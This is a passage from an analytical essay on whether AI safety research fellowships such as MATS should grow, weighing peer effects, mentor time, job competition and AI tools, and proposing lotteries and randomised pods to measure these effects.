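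Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to place only people who would otherwise never have been hired. He cited the 2024 survey, in which 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. He also said that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results, and that MATS was updating its own impact analysis.

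Speeding up a career is a legitimate aim, because a fellow who starts useful work a year early has contributed something even if she would have got there eventually. But measuring the speed-up requires an estimate of when she would have started without the programme, and for now that estimate comes from fellows themselves.

Comparing fellows with rejected applicants would provide a lot of evidence about whether fellowships work, but much less about how large they should be. As in the study of physicians at the NIH, rejected applicants would have missed out on both mentors and peers, so the comparison couldn't separate the effects of the two.

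## What does one more fellow add, and what does it cost the others?

No fellowship has measured how one more fellow changes the output of the rest. An organiser can still work out how large that change would have to be to affect her decision, and whether that size is plausible.

### When peer effects decide the matter

Suppose N fellows each produce research worth v, and let e be the percentage by which each fellow's output changes when the cohort grows by 1%. One more fellow enlarges the cohort by a fraction 1/N, so the output of each existing fellow changes by ev/N. Over all N of them, that comes to ev. So

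value of one more place = v_new + ev,

where v_new is the newcomer's own output. If a place costs c, an organiser who ignores peer effects adds it when v_new is greater than c, and one who counts them adds it when v_new + ev is greater than c. They disagree only when c lies between v_new and v_new + ev.

If doubling the cohort raises each fellow's output by 2%, e is log(1.02)/log(2), or about 0.03. If doubling raises it by 10%, e is about 0.14. If a newcomer makes each of 120 fellows only 0.1% more productive, e is 0.12.

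Existing studies hardly narrow e down. Corsini and colleagues' estimate of the effect of size in French doctoral programmes implies that e is about 0.04 in programmes of around 1,000 students. For a French economics department of 68 people, the estimates by Bosquet and colleagues imply anything from zero to about 0.6, though the high values may partly reflect successful departments hiring more people.

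Kidd put the cost of each additional MATS fellow in 2026 at $40,800. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* collected usable answers from 50 people with experience in AI alignment. Their median valuation of one extra researcher graduating from a programme like MATS was $125,000, though individual answers varied widely. On these figures, a newcomer who is as good as the average fellow is worth about three times what she costs. Peer effects would make doubling the cohort a bad investment only if they cut everyone's output by more than a third.

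The survey questions were about an average graduate, and the last person admitted may be worse. The next table shows how good she has to be, compared with the average fellow, to justify the cost of her place.

| Cost of a place | No peer effect | Doubling raises output by 2% | Doubling raises output by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,800 | 33% | 30% | 19% |
| $80,000 | 64% | 61% | 50% |

The second row is there because $40,800 may be too low. For summer 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing, a total of $43,200 before housing, meals and staff. Some fellows probably won't use all their computing budget, but the $40,800 figure also leaves out mentors' time.

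At either cost, a 2% gain from doubling moves the threshold by only three percentage points, and few organisers can judge an applicant's future work that precisely. A 10% gain would matter more, particularly if places are expensive.

### If growth makes the average peer weaker

In the comments on the grantmaking survey, one person argued that a fellow admitted only because the cohort grew must be worse than the typical fellow, since otherwise MATS would have admitted her sooner. Another, who referred to MATS as "we", replied that fellows don't form a single ranking, because mentors choose by different criteria and rarely compete for the same people. The same commenter said that an extra place sometimes lets MATS take on a mentor it would otherwise have turned away, and that mentors had found the large summer 2024 cohort more skilled than any before it.

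Both can be right, because the number and quality of applicants can rise while a cohort grows. But taking more people from the same set of applicants should lower the average at least slightly. If the ability of the 2,200 or so applicants for summer 2026 follows a normal curve and selection is perfect, the best 60 average 2.3 SD above the typical applicant and the best 120 average 2.0, a difference of 0.28 SD. Real selection is much less accurate. MATS reports that applications explain at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' ratings, a correlation of 0.5, which would halve the difference to 0.14 SD. The true difference is probably between 0.14 and 0.28 SD, because correlations among people who were already selected understate how well selection works on all applicants.

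If doubling the cohort lowers average ability by 0.2 SD, and each fellow's output falls by 0.1 SD for every 1 SD drop in her peers' average ability, then each fellow loses 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 SD of output. In the linear-in-means model, where only peers' averages matter, this loss is the whole effect of growth on the existing fellows.

The loss to the other fellows is small, about 0.003 SD if the effect is the same as Feld and Zölitz found in Maastricht tutorial groups. But the likely gains are small too. If the SD of fellows' output is half their average output, a larger loss of 0.02 SD would be 1% of output and would cancel half of a 2% gain from having more peers.

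### The chance of meeting the right person

The best argument for a positive e is that a larger cohort gives each fellow a better chance of finding the right collaborator. If each peer suits a fellow with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^(N − 1) in a cohort of N. The next table compares a fellow for whom matches are common (p = 5%) with one for whom they are rare (p = 1%).

| Chance that any one peer is a good match | Cohort of 30 | Cohort of 60 | Cohort of 120 |
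|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 25% | 45% | 70% |

The effect of these better odds on output depends on how much a good collaborator helps. If a good collaborator raises a fellow's output by 10%, doubling the cohort from 60 to 120 raises expected output by 2.4% for the fellow whose good matches are rare and by 0.4% for the one whose matches are common. For doubling to raise the first fellow's expected output by 10%, a good collaborator would have to raise her output by half. By comparison, the output of eminent life scientists' coauthors fell by 5 to 8% when the eminent scientist died.

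The formula assumes that matches are independent, so that a fellow's chance of matching with one peer is the same whether or not she matches with another. Fellowships break this assumption when they admit people in groups around a mentor. Suppose the fellows in a cohort of 120 come in threes with such similar interests that either all three suit her or none does. She then has 39 independent chances of a match outside her own group. If p is 1%, her probability of finding one there is 32%, compared with 70% if all 119 peers were independent chances.

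A fellow is also most likely to find a collaborator in her own group, because a mentor chose its members to work on related questions. In MATS's "megastream", a group of mentors who share applicants and often supervise together, the fellows on some projects meet daily, according to MATS. She would have these colleagues in a cohort of any size.

The table also assumes that a fellow finds her match if he is in the cohort. If she gets to know only 30 people well, and meets them more or less at random, her chance of finding a match when matches are rare is 26%, whether the cohort has 60 people or 600.

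### Mentors' time

A new fellow also needs supervision, and the hours have to come from somewhere. Let s be the percentage by which a fellow's output falls when the number of fellows per mentor rises by 1%, and let g be the percentage growth in mentors for each 1% growth in fellows. Then

e = (effect of more peers) − s(1 − g).

Suppose having more peers adds 0.03 to e, and s is 0.1. If the programme recruits no new mentors, e is −0.07, so a larger cohort makes each fellow less productive even though her peers help her. If the number of mentors grows in proportion to the number of fellows, e is 0.03.

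An s near 0.1 is at least reasonable. Among the French doctoral students, one more average peer under the same supervisor raised the number of students per supervisor by roughly a third and was associated with about 2.5% fewer papers. That implies an s of about 0.08, net of any help the extra peer gave.

MATS's headcounts from summer 2022 to summer 2026 imply a g of about 2. With the same invented values, e would be 0.13, and more than three-quarters of it would come from mentoring.

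However, the average number of fellows per mentor can mislead. Suppose ten mentors take one fellow each and an eleventh takes ten. The programme averages 1.8 fellows per mentor, but half of its fellows share a mentor with nine others. According to MATS, its median fellow shared a mentor with one other fellow in summer 2024 and with two others the following winter. Co-mentoring also distorts the average, because a mentor who drops in on a project counts as much as the one who runs it.

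MATS could have found willing mentors for more places, but outside advisers would have rated most of the additional mentors lower. For summer 2025, MATS received 115 applications from prospective mentors and took on 57. For the previous cohort, it asked the advisers to rate the candidates, accepted those who scored at least 7 out of 10, and added some who scored between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. It chose these cutoffs partly to fit the 80 places it expected to fill.

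MATS can also make better use of mentors' time. MATS's *Winter 2024* describes how the program's research managers began sending mentors structured reports in winter 2023–24. A mentor who has read a good report can spend the meeting on the research problem instead of catching up on the fellow's progress.

### What happens as research groups grow

A study of British life-science groups provides some direct evidence on what happens when one senior person supervises more juniors. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, asked the group leaders how many people worked for them and counted the papers each had published in the previous five years. The 398 groups averaged 7.3 people, including the leader, and 22 papers.

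Larger groups published more papers, but not in proportion to their size. The number of papers rose with group size to the power of 0.57, so a group twice as large published about 48% more. Total output grows with group size to the power of 1 + e, so e is −0.43 here. Taken at face value, this means people in larger groups are far less productive.

Cook and colleagues found a more benign explanation. A straight line fitted the data just as well as a curve:

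papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (number of members besides the leader)

| Members besides the leader | Papers in five years | Papers per person |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.8 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 21.5 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 32.9 | 2.5 |

Each extra member is associated with 1.9 more papers, regardless of group size. Output per person falls because the leader's large contribution is divided among more people, not because members get in one another's way. If members made one another more productive, each new member would add more than the last, and there is no sign of this.

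On these figures, one leader adds about as many papers as five other members. Cook and colleagues therefore recommend funding more leaders with small groups, unless a junior member costs less than a fifth as much as a leader. A fellowship faces a different choice, because its mentors would be doing research anyway. It needs only some of their time and isn't paying for the 10.1 papers that a leader adds.

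The study has weaknesses. Cook and colleagues measured group size on a single day, after the papers had come out, and successful scientists attract more money and students, so success may have led to larger groups rather than the reverse. The benefits of help within a group and the harm from crowding could also cancel each other out. The papers' quality hardly changed with group size, although groups with more doctoral students tended to publish in slightly less-cited journals, and groups with more postdoctoral researchers in more-cited ones.

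Other studies have broadly similar results. Most of the earlier work that Cook and colleagues review found that papers per member either stay the same or fall as groups grow. *Rate of publication hastens, but number of publications slows academic promotion* found that professors' total publications rise with group size up to an estimated peak of more than six people, but no more than a tenth of professors at any rank worked in groups that large. Total publications could rise over this range even if output per person fell throughout.

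### Jobs after the fellowship

The value of $125,000 per researcher depends on her going on to do useful work, and most fellows need to be hired to do that. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run AI safety talent programmes, expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to go through about 20 research fellowships in 2026. By their count, the whole field has a few thousand researchers. They think additional researchers now bring smaller returns, especially outside the top 10% of research talent, and that the field has a greater need for managers, founders and people to run programmes. They made this argument while announcing a programme to train people for those roles, but it rests partly on conversations with about 30 leaders of safety organisations.

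MATS heard something similar when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They said supervision gets worse when senior researchers take on too many juniors, so even organisations with money to spend hire only people who need little help. MATS can still have a surplus of mentors because a fellow needs a few hours of a senior researcher's week for three months, while a junior employee may need them for years. The shortage of supervision may therefore matter more after the fellowship than during it.

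Competition for jobs harms others in a way that measures of output during the programme would miss. Suppose a quarter of a fellow's $125,000 value comes from her research as a fellow and the rest from her later career. If she takes a post that an equally good applicant would otherwise have filled, and he leaves the field, her career adds nothing to the total. Her place is then worth about $31,000, which is less than it costs. If this is true of all fellows, even an e of 0.14 adds only about $4,300, which doesn't make up the difference. If there is only an even chance that she displaces someone, her place is worth about $78,000, which is more than it costs even without any peer effect.

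Kidd reported that 80% of MATS alumni from before 2025 work in AI safety, and MATS now gives 75% for those from before 2026. The lower figure could mean that jobs are harder to get, or only that the newest alumni have had less time to look. Neither figure measures how many alumni took a job that another good candidate would have done just as well.

Employers told MATS that they rely most on having worked with a candidate, or on a reference from someone they trust who has. Three months is often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. A mentor with six fellows will know each of them less well than a mentor with two, so crowding could weaken a fellow's reference even if it didn't harm her research.

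### Can AI replace some of the help from peers?

A fellow whose code breaks can now ask an AI model before she asks another fellow. In March 2026, OpenAI gave MATS access to ChatGPT Pro and the coding agent Codex, worth an estimated $120,000, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*. If AI answers most everyday questions, one of the arguments for having many peers is much weaker.

The best experiment on this took place at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) gave 776 professionals real product development problems and randomly assigned each person to work alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. People working alone with AI did as well as pairs without it. The published version, which has 791 participants, reports the same result.

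A colleague may still help someone who has AI. Suppose a person scores 10 alone, 12 with AI and 12 with a colleague. If she scores 14 with both, AI and the colleague help in different ways, and he still adds 2 points. If she scores 12 with both, he adds nothing once she has AI. Only comparing individuals with AI to pairs with AI can show which case is true. The experiment also compared having one colleague with having none, so it is better evidence about the value of a first peer than of a hundredth.

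Fellows at the end of 2026 have much stronger models than the participants did, so AI can probably replace more of a colleague's technical help, such as explaining a statistical method, than it could then. It is less likely to replace what former fellows say they valued most, because a model can't co-found an organisation with a fellow or recommend her to an employer from personal experience. Since these benefits depend on a few close relationships, AI weakens the case for a large cohort more than the case for having a cohort at all.

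AI may also make experienced people more valuable. MATS's interviewees said that senior engineers notice when AI has written badly designed code, while junior engineers often accept it and later have to rewrite it. Another beginner may well accept the same code. The interviewees also expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and research judgement to matter more. If they are right, fellows will benefit more from time with a mentor and less from each other's quick answers.

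## Can organisers arrange peers so that they help more?

Organisers can try to get fellows to help one another more by changing who meets whom, which costs much less than admitting more people. Researchers have tested several such arrangements, assigning scientists, founders and students to rooms, partners and groups. Some seem to have helped a good deal, but one harmed the students it was meant to help.

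### Ninety minutes in the same room

In early 2012, Harvard Medical School offered up to $800,000 in grants for new uses of medical imaging. Researchers who wanted to apply had to attend one of three evening events. For *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues randomly divided each evening's participants among four rooms of 28 to 43 people. For 45 minutes, half the people in each room stood beside posters of their ideas while the others walked around and talked to them, and then the two halves swapped.

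Afterwards, all 402 participants received a booklet with everyone's posters and contact details, so the experiment measures what meeting adds to written information. Of the pairs who shared a room, 0.28% applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of pairs who came on the same evening but sat in different rooms, an increase of about 75%. This means 19 pairs from the same room applied together, of which about 11 would have done so anyway.

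Boudreau and colleagues give a 95% interval of 4% to 112% for the increase, but the standard error in their main table implies a wider interval that includes zero. Reviewers scored applications from same-room pairs no higher than other applications. Neither having neighbouring posters nor the number of people in the room made a detectable difference.

If the 75% figure is roughly right, better meetings could replace much of what a larger cohort offers. Suppose any two fellows have the same small chance of becoming collaborators, however large the cohort is. Doubling the cohort from 60 to 120 gives each fellow 119 such chances instead of 59. Keeping it at 60 but having every pair share a session once would give each fellow the equivalent of 59 × 1.75, or about 103, chances. That increase is almost three-quarters of the gain from doubling. The comparison also overstates the larger cohort's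 advantage, because its members have less time for each peer.

The session mainly helped people with similar interests. Eleven of the 19 pairs worked in the same clinical area, such as neurology, compared with about one in eight of all possible pairs. The estimated effect for pairs from different areas was zero.

### The same researchers six years later

In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) tracked the publications of 306 of these researchers until 2018. During the event, the researchers had worn badges that recorded when two people stood face to face. The badge data imply that only about one in six pairs who shared a room talked for at least a minute, so someone in a room with 34 other people talked that long with about six of them.

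On average, sharing a room had no effect on how many papers a pair later wrote together, but the results differed by how much the two people's clinical areas overlapped. Pairs with partial overlap, such as a neurologist and someone who worked on both neurology and endocrinology, wrote an estimated 1.2 more joint papers if they had talked, with an interval from −0.2 to 2.6. Pairs in the same area wrote fewer joint papers and cited each other less after talking, while pairs with no overlap showed no clear change.

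The directions of these effects are more believable than their sizes, because only 1.9% of pairs (about 300) had a partial overlap, and the model predicts an impossible −2.2 citations for same-area pairs who talked. Lane and colleagues suggest that people in the same specialty compete for funding and recognition, so hearing a rival's plans may make them keep their distance.

This seems to contradict the grant results, in which same-area pairs gained the most. Both could be true if a few people in the same specialty team up quickly and the rest avoid one another. Same-area pairs who had applied for a grant together did later write about 3.7 more joint papers than those who hadn't, though they may already have been the best-suited pairs. For fellows, this suggests that people on the same topic are the most likely to start collaborating within three months, while people on neighbouring topics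 may help each other more over several years.

### Which partners give useful help?

A two-day meeting can have lasting effects if the right people advise each other. Chatterji, Delecourt and colleagues (2018, *When Does Advice Impact Startup Performance?*) randomly paired 100 founders of young Indian technology firms at a retreat in January 2016. Partners spent two days advising each other on managing people and growing their firms. Before the retreat, each founder had reported how often they set shared goals, reviewed employees' performance and gave feedback.

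Founders did better when their partner was an active manager. If the partner was one standard deviation more active, which meant using active management practices about weekly instead of monthly, the founder's firm was 28% larger after the retreat and had an 85% chance of surviving for two years instead of 75%. Counting closed firms as having no employees, a firm had an estimated 11 employees after two years if the partner was one standard deviation more active than average, and four if the partner was one standard deviation less active than average.

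The partner's business degree, funding and company size didn't explain the effect. An organiser copying this arrangement should therefore look at how people work rather than how impressive their CVs are. But every founder in the experiment had a partner, so we can't tell whether a passive partner is worse than none.

Founders who had an MBA hardly responded to their partners, whether good or bad. The same seemed true, though less clearly, of those who had attended a startup incubator or accelerator. This matters because rearranging people raises total output only if some respond more than others. Suppose a good partner adds three units to an untrained founder's output and nothing to a trained founder's. Two good partners add three units if one advises an untrained founder and the other a trained one, but six if both advise untrained founders. If everyone gained equally, reassigning good partners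 would change who benefited but not the total.

Personality may also determine who benefits. In *Conversations and Idea Generation*, Hasan and Koning (2019) randomly assigned conversation partners to participants at a startup bootcamp before they proposed new products. People who scored high on openness to experience, a trait associated with creativity, had better ideas after talking to extroverts and worse ones after talking to introverts. Less open people had mediocre ideas whoever they talked to.

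Organisers can't admit only extroverts, but they can make it easier for introverts to share what they know. The Harvard posters may have done this by stating each researcher's question, why it mattered and what the project needed. Nobody has tested whether such posters make introverts as useful to talk to as extroverts.

### Squadrons designed to help weak students

The United States Air Force Academy redesigned its squadrons to try to give the most helpful peers to the students who would gain most from them. Students with high verbal scores had seemed to help weak students and make little difference to the others, so putting them in squadrons with weak students looked likely to help the weak students without hurting anyone else.

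Carrell, Sacerdote and West tested this in *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?* (2013) on the 2,705 students who entered in 2007 and 2008. They assigned half the students to squadrons at random, as before. For the other half, a computer program chose squadrons that gave weak students as many high-scoring peers as possible. The next table compares the designed squadrons with the random ones, in points on a four-point grade scale.

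| Students, by predicted grades | Expected change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | +0.053 | −0.061 |
| Middle third | +0.016 | +0.082 |
| Top third | +0.003 | −0.012 |

The weak students' loss is about a tenth of a standard deviation and only marginally significant, but it is clearly different from the expected gain. The program had moved many middling students into squadrons of their own so that it could surround weak students with high scorers. The remaining squadrons had many strong students, many weak ones and few in between. In surveys, weak students in the designed half were much more likely than those in the random half to study with other weak students. The middling students may have gained because they no longer spent time with the weakest.

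Carrell and colleagues found similar estimates in the new random squadrons, which is evidence against Angrist's suspicion that chance partly explains the original ones. They also ran 1,000 simulations of the experiment, and weak students did worse in only 39 of them. But the simulations assume that the original estimate was correct, which Angrist doubts. The middle students' gain is better evidence that the new squadrons changed how students behaved, because the original estimates didn't predict it.

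More careful analysis beforehand probably wouldn't have revealed the danger. Carrell and colleagues checked how weak students had fared in the few earlier squadrons that happened to contain many strong and many weak students. On four of five measures, those weak students had done better than average. An organiser with a plan for grouping fellows should therefore try it on a few groups first, however well it fits past data.

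### Choices for a cohort of 120

No experiment has tested these arrangements in an AI safety fellowship, so the defaults in this table are judgements based on evidence from other settings.

| Choice | Reasonable default | Strength of evidence | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seating by topic or mixed | Put groups with related topics side by side | Moderate, but short-term and long-term results differ | Fellows ask for help only within their mentor's group, or people on the same topic stop sharing results |
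| Pods of about six | Draw them at random, with a few limits | Moderate for small groups that meet regularly, weak for the exact size | Weaker fellows consult only one another, or attendance falls |
| Fixed or rotating meetings | Rotate in the first weeks, then keep the same groups | Moderate | Nobody arranges a second conversation, or fixed meetings become progress reports without advice |
| One large site or two small ones | One site, unless topics divide cleanly | Weak | Fellows at one site can't find anyone who understands their topic |
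| Overlap with alumni | One former fellow for each pod | Weak | Alumni mostly talk to each other, or new fellows copy their projects |

**Seating.** Fellows who share a mentor already meet often, so seating them together adds little. Placing each mentor's group next to a group on a related topic gives fellows neighbours whose work partly overlaps with theirs. For example, fellows studying how to detect deception in AI models could sit beside fellows studying the models' internal workings. The desks need to be close, given that startups in a coworking hub learned little from companies more than 20 metres away.

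A cohort of 120 can be split into 20 pods of six. The best evidence for small groups is the Nanchang experiment, in which managers met monthly in groups of about ten. Assigning fellows to pods at random avoids the mistake of the designed squadrons, but an organiser should redraw any pod made up only of very experienced fellows and complete beginners.

She should also avoid leaving one woman alone in a pod, since in the Ohio study having one more woman in a small doctoral cohort seemed to help the other women. Spreading 30 women evenly across the 20 pods would leave ten pods with only one woman, whereas placing them in pairs would give 15 pods with two and five with none. The Ohio cohorts were much larger than a pod, so this is a sensible precaution more than an established benefit.

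Pods can also keep fellows' ideas varied. Architecture & Governance's *What’s the Best Way to Organize People to Generate Ideas?* reports an experiment in which people wrote slogans and stories. Some could communicate with their whole group, and others only with their neighbours in a ring. Ideas were less varied when everyone could see everyone else's. Writing slogans is very different from research, but organisers can easily let pods discuss project ideas before fellows present them to the whole cohort. Satisfaction scores alone wouldn't show whether this works, because communicating with more people made participants in the experiment happier even though their ideas were less varied.

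Meetings in rotating groups help fellows find partners, and meetings in fixed groups help them get to know the partners they have. Three sessions like Harvard's would take four and a half hours, or about 1% of a 12-week programme. With 120 fellows in four rooms of 30, each session puts 1,740 pairs in the same room. At the Harvard rate, that would create about two extra partnerships per session. The Harvard researchers also had a grant deadline about a month away. Fellows may need a similar incentive, such as a small fund for joint projects during the extension.

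After that, fellows need to work together before they commit to anything large. According to Stanford GSB's *Why You Should Have an Extrovert on Your Startup Team* (2016), entrepreneurs at an Indian bootcamp learned about a potential cofounder's ability, but not their interpersonal skills, from short conversations. They learned most by working intensively on a team. Two fellows who are thinking of starting an organisation could spend a week on a small project first. In Nanchang, managers formed more partnerships in their regular groups than with people they met once.

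**Sites.** If a fellow would work well with only one peer in a hundred, randomly splitting the cohort between two sites cuts her chance of having a match at her site from 70% to 45%. Dividing the sites by topic avoids much of this loss but separates people whose topics partly overlap. If a programme needs two sites, it could bring everyone together for two or three days near the start. The Indian founders benefited from two days with a good partner even when they lived in different cities, though the effect was about twice as large for pairs from the same city. Only ten of the 50 pairs were from the same city, so that difference is uncertain.

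**Alumni.** Former fellows know which early mistakes waste the most time, and newcomers at a Japanese company gained more from experienced teammates than long-serving staff did. But alumni also know each other, and Hasan and Koning found that startup teams with many existing ties talked less to the teams beside them. It therefore makes sense to spread alumni among the pods instead of giving them their own room. Placing one in each of the 20 pods would take 20 alumni, and fellows doing the extension are the obvious candidates. If only eight of them have good research habits, each could visit two or three pods. Filling the other 12 places with whoever is free would be riskier, because advice from a poor manager seems to have spread among the Indian founders as readily as advice from a good one.

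## How could a fellowship measure its own peer effects?

Organisers can't use fellowships' existing records to find out whether introducing pods helped or how doubling a cohort affected each fellow's work. They need to collect new data, and which data they need depends on the question.

| Question | Useful comparison |
|---|---|
| Does the programme work? | Fellows and similar applicants who didn't get in |
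| Do better peers help? | Fellows in one cohort who happen to have stronger or weaker podmates |
| Does a larger cohort help? | Cohorts of different sizes with similar fellows and supervision |

An answer to one of these questions says little about the others.

### Fellows and near misses

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a 2026 audit, found that none of the programmes it covered had published a comparison group. It proposes a regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above an admission cutoff with those just below it. Suppose a programme scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 80. Applicants who score 81 and 79 are probably about equally good. If 70% of those just above the cutoff work in AI safety 18 months later, compared with 50% of those just below it, the programme probably caused most of the difference.

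This works only if luck largely decides who lands on which side. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior safety researchers. The average rating barely changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. One of the two who turned out strongest was first rated "below average".

Thomas-Walters suggests studying past cohorts, because programmes already have the scores and anyone can look up jobs and publications online. The main outcome would be full-time work on AI safety after 18 months, and the second would be publications.

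*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) used this method to study Dutch grants for recent PhD graduates. Of those who narrowly won, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those who narrowly lost. Narrow winners were also more likely to become full professors (28% against 19%). But winning produced no jump in publications or citations, and part of the funding gap arose because narrow losers applied for fewer later grants. A fellowship could likewise improve careers without improving research, and some of its apparent benefit could arise because rejection discouraged the comparison group.

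### Five objections

For summer 2026, MATS put about 63 applicants on a waiting list. If it compared them with its 63 lowest-ranked fellows, the shares working in AI safety would have to differ by about 24 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A full regression discontinuity needs about four times as many people for the same precision, because it also has to estimate how outcomes rise with scores. Thomas-Walters recommends pooling data from several programmes or, if that isn't possible, comparing the waiting list with the lowest-ranked fellows.

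Another difficulty is that MATS has no single admission cutoff, because each mentor or group of mentors ranks its own applicants. MATS does use a common score to choose about 600 people for the final stage, but those who only just reach that stage almost never get a place. A comparison of the 590th applicant with the 610th would therefore involve two people whom MATS almost certainly rejected.

MATS could instead compare each mentor's last accepted applicant with the first rejected one. Bol and colleagues similarly compared applicants by how many ranks they were from the funding threshold. A programme whose application readers work independently could use differences in how generously they score. González-Uribe and Reyes (2019), in *Identifying and Boosting “Gazelles”*, studied a Colombian accelerator that randomly assigned judges to applicants. Some judges scored more generously than others,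 so admission depended partly on luck.

Some applicants who narrowly miss admission get into a later cohort or a similar fellowship. If 30% of them do, and benefit as much as the admitted fellows, a true effect of 20 percentage points will look like 14.

A few fellows may also account for most of a programme's value. If one fellow in 60 does half of a cohort's useful work, she was probably well above the cutoff, so a comparison of applicants near the cutoff leaves her out. Thomas-Walters replies that such people would probably have entered the field anyway, so the programme may make more difference to borderline applicants. That reply is good if the benefit is getting people into the field, but weaker if the benefit is speeding up their work, since bringing an exceptional researcher's work forward by a year could be worth more than several ordinary careers. Thomas-Walters accepts that the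 design is more useful to a funder choosing between 60 and 70 places than to one deciding whether the programme should exist.

Kidd points out that MATS's most important results, such as new organisations, typically appear 6 to 18 months after the programme. This delay is a serious problem for a new experiment but not for a study of past cohorts, whose members have already had that time.

### Should a lottery decide some places?

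One commenter on the audit suggested that MATS choose one round of fellows at random from its best applicants. This would remove most doubts about whether fellows and rejected applicants were comparable.

Kidd objected that AI may reach human level within a few years, so admitting even slightly weaker fellows could hurt the field. He also said that mentors are volunteers who want to work only with the best people, and that MATS can't make them take anyone else. Others replied that rankings among strong applicants are mostly noise, so choosing among them by lottery would hardly lower the quality of fellows.

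A limited lottery would answer much of Kidd's objection. A mentor with two places could choose one fellow and name three others she would be equally happy to supervise, and MATS could pick the second fellow at random from those three. Mentors with a clear favourite for both places could opt out. The result would apply only to applicants whom mentors found hard to choose between, but an organiser deciding whether to add places is mainly interested in people like them.

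Career programmes have run lotteries before. Animal Advocacy Careers, which advises people who want to help animals through their work, randomly offered advice calls to 68 of 134 applicants and an online course to 161 of 321. Its survey six months after they applied gave encouraging results, but people who had been turned away were less likely to answer, which could have biased the comparison. A reanalysis found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. The organisation also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn, which avoids the problem of missing answers. A commenter recommended having those jobs judged by someone who didn't know which group each person was in.

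### Why near misses can't reveal peer effects

Even a perfect version of this study would measure only how a place affects the marginal fellow, the person admitted because the cohort was one place larger. That is useful because her gain is a large part of the value of adding a place. But the comparison can't separate the benefit of peers from the benefit of a mentor or a stipend. It also can't measure her effect on the other fellows, because they are all on the same side of the cutoff.

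If a programme uses a cutoff to decide who gets one of its components, researchers can estimate that component's effect separately. At Start-Up Chile, about 20 of the 100 or so startups in each cohort won places in an entrepreneurship school after a pitching contest. This let Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee separate the effect of the schooling from that of cash and office space. A fellowship with too few desks in its main office could isolate the effect of working near peers by allocating the desks by lottery and giving everyone the same mentoring.

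### Pods drawn by lottery

After mentors have chosen their fellows, a fellowship can test whether better peers help by randomly assigning the fellows to pods, desks or shared housing. This leaves the mentors' choices intact, so Kidd's main objections to an admissions lottery don't apply.

Simply comparing the groups that mentors choose would bring back the problem of able people ending up together. *Social Interactions in Endogenous Groups* (Sheng and Sun, 2023) studies settings where people and groups choose each other. In data on Chilean high schools, ignoring this selection overstated peer effects.

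An organiser may want to randomly assign fellows to pods separately within each site or research area. Each site or area then needs at least two pods, because the estimate compares pods within the same site or area (Zeng, 2026, *Estimation and Inference for Peer Effects under Conditional Random Assignment*). If London has only six fellows and they form one pod, they contribute nothing to the estimate. The assignment should allow fellows who share a mentor to be in different pods, or the effect of podmates will be hard to separate from the effect of the mentor.

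She can then test whether fellows with abler podmates do better. *Randomization tests for peer effects in group formation experiments* (Basse, Ding and colleagues, 2019) presents tests that suit small cohorts because they rely on the lottery. In the simplest version, a computer redraws the pods thousands of times under the original rules, keeping each fellow's result the same. If the real pods show a stronger link between podmates' ability and fellows' results than 95% of the redrawn ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. Exclusion bias affects the redrawn pods too, so it doesn't distort the test.

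### How many fellows would it take?

Suppose we measure both ability and output in standard deviations. In random pods of m people drawn from N fellows, the standard error of the estimated peer effect is roughly

√((m − 1)/N).

Larger pods make the estimate less precise because average ability varies less from pod to pod. With 120 fellows in pods of six, the standard error is √(5/120), or 0.20. An experiment can reliably detect an effect about 2.8 times its standard error, so fellows whose podmates were one SD more able would have to produce work about 0.57 SD better. At Maastricht, students whose own past grades were one SD higher did better by about that much.

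| Random groups | Standard error with 120 fellows | Smallest effect reliably detected | Fellows needed to detect an effect of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 0.09 | 0.26 | about 780 |
| Pods of four | 0.16 | 0.44 | about 2,400 |
| Pods of six | 0.20 | 0.57 | about 3,900 |
| Pods of ten | 0.27 | 0.77 | about 7,100 |

A programme with three 120-person cohorts a year would need 11 years to collect 3,900 fellows, but just over two years to collect 780. Randomly assigning roommates or desk partners is therefore much more practical, although one partner may influence a fellow less than five podmates would.

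The formula makes several simplifying assumptions, most of them optimistic. It assumes that ability is measured perfectly. If application scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with true ability, the measured effect halves and the experiment with pods of six needs about 16,000 fellows instead of 3,900. The formula also assumes that podmates share no other influences on their work. If shared influences such as a noisy room explain 10% of the variation in output, the 3,900 rises to about 5,500. If fellows' own earlier records explain a quarter of the variation, adjusting for them lowers the 3,900 to about 2,900. The formula also assumes that the effect is linear and that no results are missing.

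Organisers can get more information from the same number of people by making pods differ more than they would by chance. *Proximity, Similarity, and Friendship Formation* (2022) describes a dormitory experiment that split students into two types at the median and set the share of each type among a student's peers at 0%, 50% or 100%. If a fellowship put half of its fellows in pods of similar ability and half in evenly mixed pods, it would need about 2,600 fellows instead of 3,900. But some of the weakest fellows would then have only weak podmates, and many organisers would reasonably refuse to arrange that.

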